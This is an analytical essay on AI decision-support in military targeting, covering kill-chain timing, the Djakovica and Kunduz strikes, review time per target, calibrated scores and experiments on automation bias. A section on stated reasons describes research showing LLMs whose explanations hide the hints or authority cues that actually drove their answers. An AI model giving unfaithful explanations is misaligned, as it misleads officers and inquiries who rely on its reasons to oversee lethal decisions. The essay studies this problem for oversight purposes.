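To stop an attack, a force has to complete a chain of five stages. A sensor must pick up the new information, a system must process it, a person must notice it, someone must judge what it means, and the order to stop must reach whoever controls the weapon. The attack stops only if

sensing + processing + noticing + judging + transmitting ≤ time left

where "time left" runs from the change on the ground to the last moment at which anyone can stop the weapon.

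In a hypothetical strike on a command post in a warehouse, a bus drops off thirty displaced people there twelve minutes before that last moment. A drone passes over every ten minutes, and its next pass is five minutes after the bus arrives. The table compares three ways of running the operation.

| Stage | Original plan | Processing cut to one second | Drone looks every two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
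| Sensing (wait for the next look) | 5 min | 5 min | 2 min at most |
| Processing | 1 min | 1 s | 1 min |
| Noticing | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Judging | 3 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| Transmitting | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Total | 13 min | 12 min 1 s | 10 min at most |
| Result with 12 min left | Attack proceeds | Order is one second late | Attack stops |

Looking more often saves the bus passengers even with the slow software, whereas making the software sixty times faster does not, because processing was never the main delay. A supplier could truthfully advertise the faster version as "near-instant change detection", so a buyer should ask for the total time, including the time between looks.

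Even continuous video could not stop this attack if the bus arrived seven minutes before the deadline, because the other four stages take eight minutes. Changing the order of the stages can reduce that time. If whoever notices the bus can send a hold order at once, and the staff judge the situation afterwards, the original plan takes 5 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 10 minutes and the order arrives in time. This follows Quéguiner's advice to suspend and then ask. It works well for a warehouse, which will still be there later. If the target is a launcher about to fire at a city, a mistaken hold could also lead to deaths, so the force may need to judge first.

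### Two attacks that took too long to stop

The ICTY committee's timeline of the convoy attack near Djakovica in April 1999 suggests that NATO may have called it off more slowly than the usual account implies. Aircrew identified the vehicles as a military convoy at 12.16 and dropped bombs at 12.19. At about 12.40 someone voiced doubt, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys that large. One F-16 appears to have dropped three more bombs between 12.35 and 12.45, so some may have fallen after the doubt was raised. The order to suspend the attack seems to have come at around 13.00. But the committee concluded that NATO suspended the attack as soon as anyone suspected that civilians were present. This fits the timeline only if the doubt voiced at about 12.40 was not yet a suspicion that civilians were present.

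On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew believed they were firing at a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says that they opened fire at about 2.08 a.m. From about 2.19, MSF staff told several American officials that the hospital was under attack, but it was unclear at first who was attacking it. The warning went through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground understood it and halted the strike at about 2.38. Investigators counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later put the figure at 42.

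It took 19 minutes to turn the warning into an order, and most of that time was spent working out what the warning meant and passing it along. According to an earlier official account, reported by The Washington Times (2015), hospital staff got through to headquarters at 2.20, but the command cell took 17 minutes to realise the mistake. On that account, the gunship had already stopped firing by then, so the warning did not end the attack.

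The crew had also had doubts before firing. According to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), the coordinates they received pointed to an open field. They found a large complex nearby, asked whether it was the target, and heard within fifteen seconds that it was. They then watched it for ten minutes. The crew was right to ask, but confirmation helps only if the person who answers has different information. The hospital roughly matched the description of the intended building, so the ground team may have based its answer on that description alone.

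*'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reported that the gunship had also lost an important communications system on the way, so it could not receive updates from several headquarters. MSF asked who was responsible for calling off an attack by an aircraft in that condition. A force should be able to answer that question before take-off. When the link that would carry an order to stop has failed, the crew cannot take silence from headquarters to mean that nothing has changed.

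### How software can help

At Kunduz, headquarters had the hospital's coordinates and the no-strike list. A minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of their target, and nobody noticed that they matched the hospital's. A computer can make that comparison in well under a second. An alert might not have reached the crew before the first shots, but the firing lasted half an hour, so even an alert that took five minutes to arrive could have prevented most of it.

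The American military adopted a simpler remedy. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) says that aircraft now carry the no-strike list, so that crews rely less on communications after take-off. This largely removes the transmitting stage for places already on the list, but someone still has to radio the crew about a clinic that opens during the flight.

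Computer vision could help with the sensing and noticing stages. NATO said the vehicles in the Djakovica convoy looked like tractors in the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye from the aircraft's altitude. The pilots, most of them alone in the cockpit, had to fly and identify the target at the same time. A detector running on the video might have labelled the tractors while the pilot was looking out of the window.

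LLMs could check new reports against the reasons for an approval, which older alarms cannot do. Suppose the file on a warehouse records that the attack depends on the eastern hall being empty, the command post still being in use, and the strike happening in daylight. An LLM could read every incoming message for anything that contradicts one of these assumptions. For example, a report about road conditions might also mention blankets, which could suggest that people are sleeping in the eastern hall. This requires planners to write the assumptions down, because an LLM cannot check new reports against a file that contains only the word "approved".

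### Missed alerts and false alarms

The software may show no alert because it detected no change, because cloud blocked the camera, or because thirty people walked indoors between two passes. An operator who would otherwise have checked the video may assume in all three cases that nothing has changed. The display should at least show when the sensor last had a clear view, and of which part of the site.

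False alarms are harder to deal with because looking more often, the remedy for slow sensing, produces more of them. Suppose the same force is watching 100 targets, and the software wrongly reports a change in 1 per cent of its looks. With a look at each target every ten minutes, it makes 600 looks an hour and raises 6 false alarms. If an officer needs three minutes to judge each one, they take 18 minutes. With a look every two minutes, the software raises 30 false alarms an hour, which take 90 minutes to judge. One officer cannot keep up, so alerts queue up. When the bus arrives at the warehouse, the alert may wait far longer than the two minutes allowed for noticing it, so looking more often could fail to save the people there, even though it saved them when the force was watching a single target.

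Officers will also adapt to the alarms they see, and can become careless without being trained to. If a real change occurs once a day and false alarms come every two minutes, there will be more than 700 false alarms for each real one, so an officer who starts closing them unread will be right almost every time.

A force could assign more officers, attack fewer targets at once, or limit frequent looks to the last half hour before each strike. It could also raise the threshold for an alert, but then the software will miss more real changes. The right threshold depends on the target. A false alarm about a fixed depot delays the strike, so the threshold can be low, but a false alarm about a moving launcher may let it escape.

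### Approving targets in batches

Suppose a commander approves 40 targets at 6.00 for strikes at 14.00. Article 57 sets no maximum time between approval and attack, and planned strikes have always been approved in advance. Early approval gives staff time to compare targets with one another, and a lawyer can read the files without the time pressure of a drone already overhead.

Targets can change in the eight hours after approval. If each target had a 1 per cent chance per hour of changing in a way that would make the attack unlawful, the chance over eight hours would be about 7.7 per cent per target (1 − 0.99⁸), or about three of the 40. The real chance would be much lower for a buried bunker and much higher for a house where one man is supposed to be staying. At 6.00 the commander cannot know which targets will change, so nothing has become apparent about any of them. But a reasonable commander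 would know that some approvals are likely to go out of date. A commander who approves all 40 without arranging for anyone to recheck them is therefore accepting about three unlawful strikes.

Software can make this worse by changing a plan without sending it back for approval. In the earlier example of a warehouse beside a block of flats, the estimate was 3 deaths by day and 12 at night. If an aircraft is late and a matching algorithm moves the strike from 14.00 to 22.00, the approval may still show as valid even though the commander accepted an estimate of 3 deaths, not 12. No human would then have made the legally significant decision to go ahead at 22.00. Dorsey and Bo (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that AI decision-support systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in such decisions.

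Blanchard and Bruun observe that decision-support systems can be hard to distinguish from autonomous weapons, depending on how forces use them. For example, when forces approve targets in batches with no further review, the legal assessment may be eight hours old when the weapon strikes.

Batch approval is therefore compatible with the duty only if each approval is conditional. Every target needs its own recorded assumptions and an expiry time for its approval. It also needs a named person who is watching, or receiving the alerts, and who can order a hold without finding the commander first. It makes sense to let more people stop an attack than approve one. The number of strikes under way at once should not exceed what the people watching can follow, which in the example above was fewer than 100 for one officer.

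Outsiders have little evidence of whether forces work this way. The official totals for the Iran campaign do not include the number of approved strikes that were called off. Publishing that number, with broad categories of reasons, would reveal little to an enemy and would provide some evidence that people were reconsidering approvals when the facts changed.

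## Speed, delay and the time left for review

Giving an approval properly takes time, and so does reconsidering one. In targeting, "latency", or delay, can refer to how long a model takes to answer, how old the information behind the answer is, or how long a person has to examine the answer before deciding. A faster model gives its answer sooner, but the information behind it is no newer, though it can look newer. The person can also end up with less time to examine the answer than before.

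### Three delays

Suppose planners are preparing files on places like Site 417, the invented compound that somebody last checked in 2021. Their model needs five minutes to prepare each file, so at most twelve an hour reach the approving officer, who can read one while the model prepares the next. The force then installs a model that needs ten seconds. If the planners keep requesting files without a pause and the officer has to keep up, the delays for Site 417 change as follows:

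| Delay | Slow model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Response delay (from question to answer) | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Data age (from the last check of the site to the answer) | 5 years | 5 years |
| Review time (what the officer has for each file) | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |

The slow model kept the queue short, although nobody installed it for that purpose. With a faster model, the force could still give the officer five minutes per file by sending only twelve an hour. But a force that bought the faster model to strike more targets probably won't do that.

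The age of the data is also harder to notice when the answer appears almost at once, perhaps beside live video. To get newer information, someone has to look at the site again. If a fresh satellite image takes six hours to obtain, a model that answers in seconds instead of five minutes cuts the wait for a current answer from six hours and five minutes to just over six hours. When every other step takes seconds, six hours starts to feel like an unreasonable delay, so staff will be more tempted to use the old image.

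Admiral Cooper has said that AI helps CENTCOM's planners do hours or days of work in seconds, according to Defense One. Much of that work was presumably searching and retyping, which is no loss, but some of it may have been an analyst reading the attachments. The total time saved does not show how much of each was cut. Defense One concludes from the Minab strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. That may be true of the last days before the strike, but the record had already been wrong for years, so speed cannot explain how the error arose.

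### Minutes per target

The average time available for each target is the number of people on duty multiplied by the minutes each works, divided by the number of targets. Suppose a headquarters keeps 20 reviewers and 5 legal advisers on duty around the clock, which requires at least 60 reviewers and 15 legal advisers working eight-hour shifts. This provides 28,800 person-minutes of reviewer time a day (20 × 1,440) and 7,200 of legal adviser time.

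| Pace | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, 5 legal advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day | 288 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 340 a day (the average in Iran) | 85 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 29 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 1.2 minutes | 18 seconds |

The top row is roughly the pace before Maven, if Just Security is right that the number of targets selected on the first day in Iran was ten times what the military could previously process. The bottom row comes from Woodcock and Dorsey, who report that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

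Whether 29 minutes is enough depends on what the reviewer has to do. For a fixed building, plausible times might be:

- Open the original record and check its dates: 3 minutes
- Read the attached reports: 10 minutes
- Compare recent images with older ones: 8 minutes
- Work out whether the sources are independent: 5 minutes
- Check the no-strike list and the neighbouring buildings: 2 minutes
- Ask the analyst a question and record the answer: 7 minutes

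That makes 35 minutes per target. At 1,000 targets a day, the headquarters would need 25 reviewers on duty instead of 20, which any large force could arrange. At 1,000 an hour, it would need 584 on duty, or about 1,750 people in three shifts. That is nearly as many as the 2,000 people in the targeting cell whose performance the Army matched with 20 people using Maven.

Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 300 words in 1.2 minutes. That is enough time for the summary of Site 417 and perhaps the draft nomination, but not for the eleven reports attached to the record, one of which mentions the farming cooperative.

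The lawyers have even less time. In the planning process that Defense One describes, a lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes, so the lawyer has to compare ways to attack as well as read a description of the target. Seven minutes might be enough for an isolated radar with a clear file, but it would not be enough for a warehouse beside a block of flats, where the lawyer should ask how many people the casualty estimate assumes are at home. Eighteen seconds is slightly less than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported spending on each of Lavender's targets.

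### What the averages leave out

The figures are too pessimistic about targets that analysts developed long before the war. For those, most of the 35 minutes of work could already be complete, leaving only an update. How much this helps depends on how many files were complete and up to date. According to the former DIA analyst whom Woodcock and Dorsey cite, Iran had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and analysts had fully developed only a small share of them. That share could still be several thousand targets, enough for the opening days if planners chose them first. But the analyst also says that updates were far behind schedule, and updating is the only part of the work that can't be done years in advance.

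The goal of 1,000 an hour is also for generating targets, not approving them. At that rate, software would produce as many targets in 13 hours as American forces hit in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign. No air force could strike them all, so reviewers would only need to read the files at the top of the list, and the software's ranking would determine which files those were.

In other ways, the averages overstate the time available for each file. Files do not arrive evenly, and if 400 of the day's 1,000 come in within two hours, the reviewers have 6 minutes for each. If two people have to read every file independently, the average falls from 29 minutes to 14. Extra staff also help less with a launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, because twenty people cannot read one file twenty times faster than one person.

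Checking AI output also takes time. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, ran a workshop on an imagined crisis over Taiwan and offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that would propose military options and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system so that they could interpret its advice. According to the workshop's account, AI produces data as well as sorting it, and decision-makers would have to spend precious time authenticating the additional material. In the testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) reported that the number of users had quadrupled and daily "AI data consumption" had grown eightfold. If both figures cover the same systems and period, data consumption per user has doubled.

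The military AI bills in the Senate leave open how much time operators need for their involvement to work as a safeguard, according to Just Security. A letter to Congress publicised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls for the person approving a target to have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". No single number of minutes could guarantee that, because a tank in open desert needs less study than a house. But a force could time its reviewers on a sample of files and use the results to work out how many targets it can accept in a day.

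### Haste the attacker has chosen

A commander whose staff had 1.2 minutes for each target might say that no further check was feasible. The settled definition of "feasible" does not distinguish circumstances the enemy created from those the attacker created.

The commander's argument has merit because the definition expressly includes military considerations, and pace is one of them. Hitting radars, air defences and missile launchers simultaneously gives the enemy no chance to move them or fire back. IHL does not prescribe how long a campaign should last, and an officer who receives a list at midnight for strikes at dawn did not choose the timetable.

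If attackers could always rely on time pressure they had created themselves, the duty to verify targets would have almost no content, because they could make any check infeasible by scheduling the strike before the check could finish. Article 57 also counts against this excuse. Its rule on means and methods covers timing, so attackers must already choose when to strike with a view to sparing civilians, and it would be odd if that choice released them from checking the target. The duty of constant care covers military operations as a whole, so it also applies to the planner who decides how many files the staff will process each day.

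No treaty provision states it, but the more convincing reading is that commanders who choose to act quickly can rely on the lack of time for review only if they had a military reason for the speed and that reason applies to the particular target. If a launcher is about to fire at a city, a quick look may be all that is feasible. On the opening night of a war, surprise may justify hitting 300 air defence and missile sites together, but it does not justify adding a naval storehouse that will still be there days later. By the twelfth day, a commander who rushes a strike on a fixed depot to match the previous day's total has no military reason for the rush.

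Sometimes an operation can leave out one target with little effect, but leaving out every unchecked target might ruin it. If a plan depends on 1,000 simultaneous strikes and the staff have checked only 600 of the targets, the force has to start later or find more reviewers. A state that chooses when to open a campaign can usually do either. Once the fighting has started, it may be able to do neither, and then less checking is feasible.

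This reading also affects who is at fault. A reviewer with 72 seconds may have done everything anyone could in that time. But the people who set that pace are among "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the customary rule binds the whole party to the conflict, so the reviewer's lack of time does not excuse them.

### Whether the pace lowers the standard

Even if haste is no excuse in law, investigators who apply the reasonable commander standard might come to accept it in practice. If every headquarters spends one minute on a file, an officer who spent one minute looks normal, and an inquiry may call the resulting mistake reasonable. Once an inquiry has accepted one minute, other forces can plan on it. The shift that Woodcock and Dorsey warn of could happen this way, though they insist that the legal obligations stay in force.

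The wording of the standard offers some protection because it refers to a reasonable commander rather than a typical one, and a whole profession can be careless. Software can also raise the standard. Once a screen can show the date of the last observation in a second, an officer has no good excuse for not looking at it. AI therefore makes each check quicker, but a faster campaign leaves less time for all of them together. The net effect will depend largely on what inquiries accept. The Minab inquiry will be an early indication if the Pentagon publishes it, because some of Cohen's sources gave "expediency" as the reason commanders bypassed the warnings.

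### The military case for speed

David Deptula, a retired American lieutenant general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. His standard is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. A fast process can meet that standard, and sometimes only a fast one will save lives. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous targeting, also accepts that AI's speed has operational value.

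Speed can also give people more time to think. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes proponents' argument that AI tools reduce the cognitive burden on staff. Suppose 900 of a day's 1,000 targets are simple, such as missile bunkers far from any town, and software prepares those files well enough that each needs only 10 minutes of review. Those reviews take 9,000 of the 28,800 person-minutes. The remaining 19,800 allow more than three hours for each of the 100 hard cases, instead of 29 minutes.

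This is a good argument for using AI to sort the work, but only if the software can identify the hard cases. The Minab school would probably have looked like a simple case, because its record described a military building beside a naval base. A better sorting rule would classify a case as hard if the last observation is old or civilians live nearby, whatever the record calls the building.

The time saved also disappears if the force uses it to attack more targets. Suppose that at 1,000 targets a day, reviewers have 29 minutes per file and spend 20 of them collecting documents, which leaves about 9 for judgment. Software then cuts the collecting to 2 minutes, and the force triples its targets. Reviewers now have 9.6 minutes per file, which leaves 7.6 for judgment, less than they had before the software.

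Public information suggests that the American military has not used the time saved for more rigorous review. The best-known result of the Maven exercises was a much smaller staff. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), the Pentagon's Inspector General also found that the department had started to shut down its programme for reducing civilian harm, which it is legally required to maintain. Deptula's distinction is still useful, but when each target takes 72 seconds, it is hard to say what the human adds that would make the software only a support.

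### The September 2026 hearing

These concerns reached Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass legislation. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

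Some of the witnesses and their organisations had stated their positions before the hearing. In May, Feldstein (2026) argued in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War* that the scale of AI-enabled conflict would test the limits of protecting civilians. In June, Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), published the same month, asks companies and states to stop providing AI systems for the kill chain. More than 200 groups and advocates supported it, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). They say a "human in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard because, at the speed these systems operate, it risks "rubber-stamping" the killing.

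A complete halt would end the pressure that AI puts on reviewers, but it would also remove tools that could find an overlooked lease or an old date. A narrower House bill from July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If that check took ten minutes, a force with 1,000 such targets a day would need 7 more people on duty. At 1,000 an hour, it would need 167. The requirement would therefore be easy to meet at the pace of the first day in Iran, but a serious obstacle to the pace the Pentagon reportedly wants.

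## Opaque outputs and human deference to them

More time helps an officer review an AI system's output only if the system provides enough information to judge it and the officer is willing to disagree with it. Opacity and deference are separate problems. An output is opaque if the officer cannot find out how the system produced it or what it is based on. An officer defers by accepting an output despite other evidence that should have made the officer question it.

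### What an officer may be unable to see

Nobody, including the engineers who built it, can read the rules inside a modern *model*. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs match the examples, and the rules exist only in those numbers. In a report for the ICRC, Arthur Holland Michel imagines software that is more likely to mark a vehicle as hostile if it drives unusually, comes from a particular area and appears soon after enemy action nearby. A family fleeing the fighting might show all three signs. Verifying the target includes asking whether such signs have an innocent explanation, but an officer who sees only the word "hostile" cannot ask this because he or she doesn't know which signs the vehicle showed.

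Evidence that the model did not use would help people check an opaque output. Test results would also help, but only if the test conditions were very similar to those in which the model is being used. Holland Michel illustrates how subtle differences in data collection can cause errors with a US Air Force targeting tool that seemed to succeed 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure was nearer 25 per cent.

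A recommendation is harder to assess when one system does several jobs and shows only the final result. Suppose software identifies a vehicle correctly 90 per cent of the time, gets its military role right in 80 per cent of those cases, and predicts its next position correctly in 90 per cent of those. All three answers behind a recommendation to strike are then correct only about 65 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). If the screen showed each answer, an analyst could question the role and an operator could check the position, but an officer who sees only the recommendation can only decide whether to trust the whole system.

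A *summary without its sources* mainly keeps users from meeting their duty to check that information is still current, as in the invented case of Site 417. This is fairly easy to fix. Software can date each claim, link it to the passage that supports it, and keep words such as "probable". The links cover only what the summary contains, so the screen should also list the documents that the summary did not use. At Site 417, users could have opened the report on the lease from that list with one click.

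Officers may also not know what a *confidence score* measures. The 0.71 beside "heavy truck" at Site 417 could mean that the shape closely resembled trucks in the training data, or that 71 per cent of such labels proved right in a test. Neither figure is the probability that the compound is a military objective. An officer who confuses these measures cannot apply the rule on doubt, or estimate the chance that civilians are present when judging proportionality. Holland Michel found no generally accepted standards for conveying uncertainty to users. Even a label that is certain can mislead, because the enemy soldier it correctly identifies may be wounded or surrendering, and therefore protected from attack.

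Sometimes the information exists, but secrecy keeps it from the officer. One unit may withhold details about a source from another to protect an informant. The second unit then can't tell whether two reports come from the same person, and may never hear of a doubt that should lead it to suspend the attack. If the wider plan is secret too, the officer can't weigh the military advantage. The first unit can often share the date of an observation, the type of source and any known doubts without naming anyone. A colleague with the right clearance can read the rest.

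A vendor may withhold its training data and test results. This obstructs the state's review of new weapons and leaves officers unaware of what mistakes to expect. An armed force can test the product on its own data without seeing the code, but it needs to know whenever the vendor changes the model, because earlier test results may no longer apply.

### What a calibrated score tells an officer

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the nominations that score 0.9, about 90 per cent should prove correct. Suppose a force investigates 300 past nominations and finds the following:

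| Score shown | Nominations checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 51 | 51% |

If the scores were calibrated, 210 of the 300 nominations would have been correct (90 + 70 + 50). Only 186 were, so the system is overconfident. A commander who approves only nominations scored 0.9 would expect 10 mistakes in every 100 but make 28. The force could fix the display by showing 72 per cent instead of 0.9. The scores are still useful for ranking because nominations with higher scores are correct more often.

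Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a system that gave every nomination the average of 62 per cent would be perfectly calibrated on this sample but no help in choosing between targets. The correction also holds only in conditions similar to those of the check. In a province with fewer military buildings, the share of correct nominations at each score would fall. With only 100 cases, the true rate behind the 72 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 80 per cent. A force at war may struggle to collect even that many cases, because it often never learns whether a building it destroyed was military.

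If an officer asks an LLM how sure it is, the model may write "90 per cent". That number is generated text like the rest of the answer. It could be calibrated, but nobody can know until someone has compared a few hundred such statements with the facts. Phrases such as "highly likely" are harder to test because they give no number to compare.

### Why an LLM's stated reasons may not be the real ones

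An officer could also ask the LLM why it ranked Site 417 sixth, and would get a fluent answer. But the model writes its explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting which words should follow, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the ranking. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this reasoning may also be unfaithful.

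Researchers usually test a model's explanations by adding an influence to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues suggested wrong answers to models or changed the order of multiple-choice options. The models' answers changed, but their explanations did not mention these influences. In some versions of the test, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), the prompt attributed an answer to an authority figure. Newer reasoning models do better but are still unreliable. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

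A planner in a headquarters might hint at an answer by starting a question to an LLM with "The colonel thinks this is a launcher depot". The LLM could agree because of the hint but cite the trucks in the satellite image as its reason. The colonel would then read the answer as independent support.

Stated reasoning deserves more trust when the model needs it to perform the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that such reasoning tends to be faithful, and that models sometimes keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer. A long calculation of flight times, which the model has to work through in steps, is therefore a better record of its reasoning than a paragraph on why a site matters. Model size is a poor guide to faithfulness. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reads earlier experiments as showing more unfaithfulness in larger models, while *Does Inference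 Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reads some of the same experiments the other way.

Testers can check a model's explanation rather than rely on it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training LLMs to be consistent with themselves, describes changing the factor that the model called decisive and checking whether the answer changes as its reasoning implies. If an LLM says that heavy vehicles made Site 417 important, a tester can delete the vehicles from the file and have the model rank the sites again. If Site 417 still ranks sixth, the vehicles were not decisive.

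A model's explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons are not what led to the recommendation. The officer approving the strike can still check those reasons. If one stated reason is that last week's image shows a launcher, the officer can open the image and look. But the officer won't think to check influences that the explanation omits. Unfaithful explanations are a bigger problem for an inquiry, which cannot accept them as a record of why the site reached the top of the list.

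### Experiments on people who review machine advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that over-reliance on a system erodes the user's ability to control it. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, undue distrust of machine advice.

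Trusting a system too much and trusting it too little can both be deadly. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, although the ship's combat system had, by one account, correctly identified it as a civilian airliner. Holland Michel partly blames a confusing interface, so distrust of the system may not fully explain the crew's decision.

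The older baseline for military tasks is a 2022 survey experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten more pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

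Willingness to switch to the AI's answer was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But the figures include every switch, even those to the right answer, so they measure reliance on the AI rather than mistakes.

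*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
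|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of those trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful because, judging by the counts, the percentages in the second row include trials with correct advice, which could not have misled anyone. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

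Kahn and colleagues use the last row to measure algorithm aversion, and they conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This looks doubtful. About half of the cadets' 516 trials would have included correct advice, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those, or nearly nine in ten. In most of those 229 trials, their first answer was probably already right. Kahn and colleagues concede that people may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence on aversion, though it is good evidence on deference to wrong advice.

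The reason for the cadets' advantage is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military and AI training, but they did not test either. The cadets knew more about AI, but background in AI had no detectable effect after controlling for the other differences. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, though five rounds measure skill only roughly. The two surveys were also three years apart, and LLMs spread in between. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

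Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while the description made almost no difference to the public. Giving weight to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with accuracy. A false or outdated test certificate could therefore mislead conscientious officers more than careless ones.

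### Experiments closer to real targeting

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no automation bias.

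This finding is the best evidence against the assumption that officers will approve whatever the machine proposes. It doesn't refute the reports about Lavender, whose users worked under wartime pressure and without researchers recording their decisions. Lower approval of the software's proposals also doesn't show how many wrong ones the officers would catch, because they could distrust every proposal slightly and still approve most of the wrong ones.

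*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers in Australia. The trainees watched video clips, controlled a simulated gun and decided whether to shoot someone who might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips had AI-style labels, some correct and some wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference. The trainees had been warned that the labels could be wrong, and they could also see the person directly. With only 81 participants, the margins of error were also wide enough to hide a substantial effect.

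Medical experiments have found much stronger deference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On those 12, correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a similar pattern among 223 health professionals, with wrong AI advice making them less accurate than they were without help.

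The radiologists' task resembles much of targeting more closely than the aircraft-picture task does. The evidence was ambiguous, checking it took effort, and the system had just been right ten times in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. If so, people using a targeting tool that makes few mistakes will be more likely to miss the ones it does make.

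Effort and time pressure also affect how much people defer to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI help and corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on reading tissue samples, people relied on the AI more under time pressure. The AI also seemed to reduce the overall loss of accuracy caused by haste, so a force could see its average results improve while its officers became worse at catching the software's errors. The experiment used a countdown, but in practice time pressure usually comes from the number of cases, as it does in a targeting headquarters.

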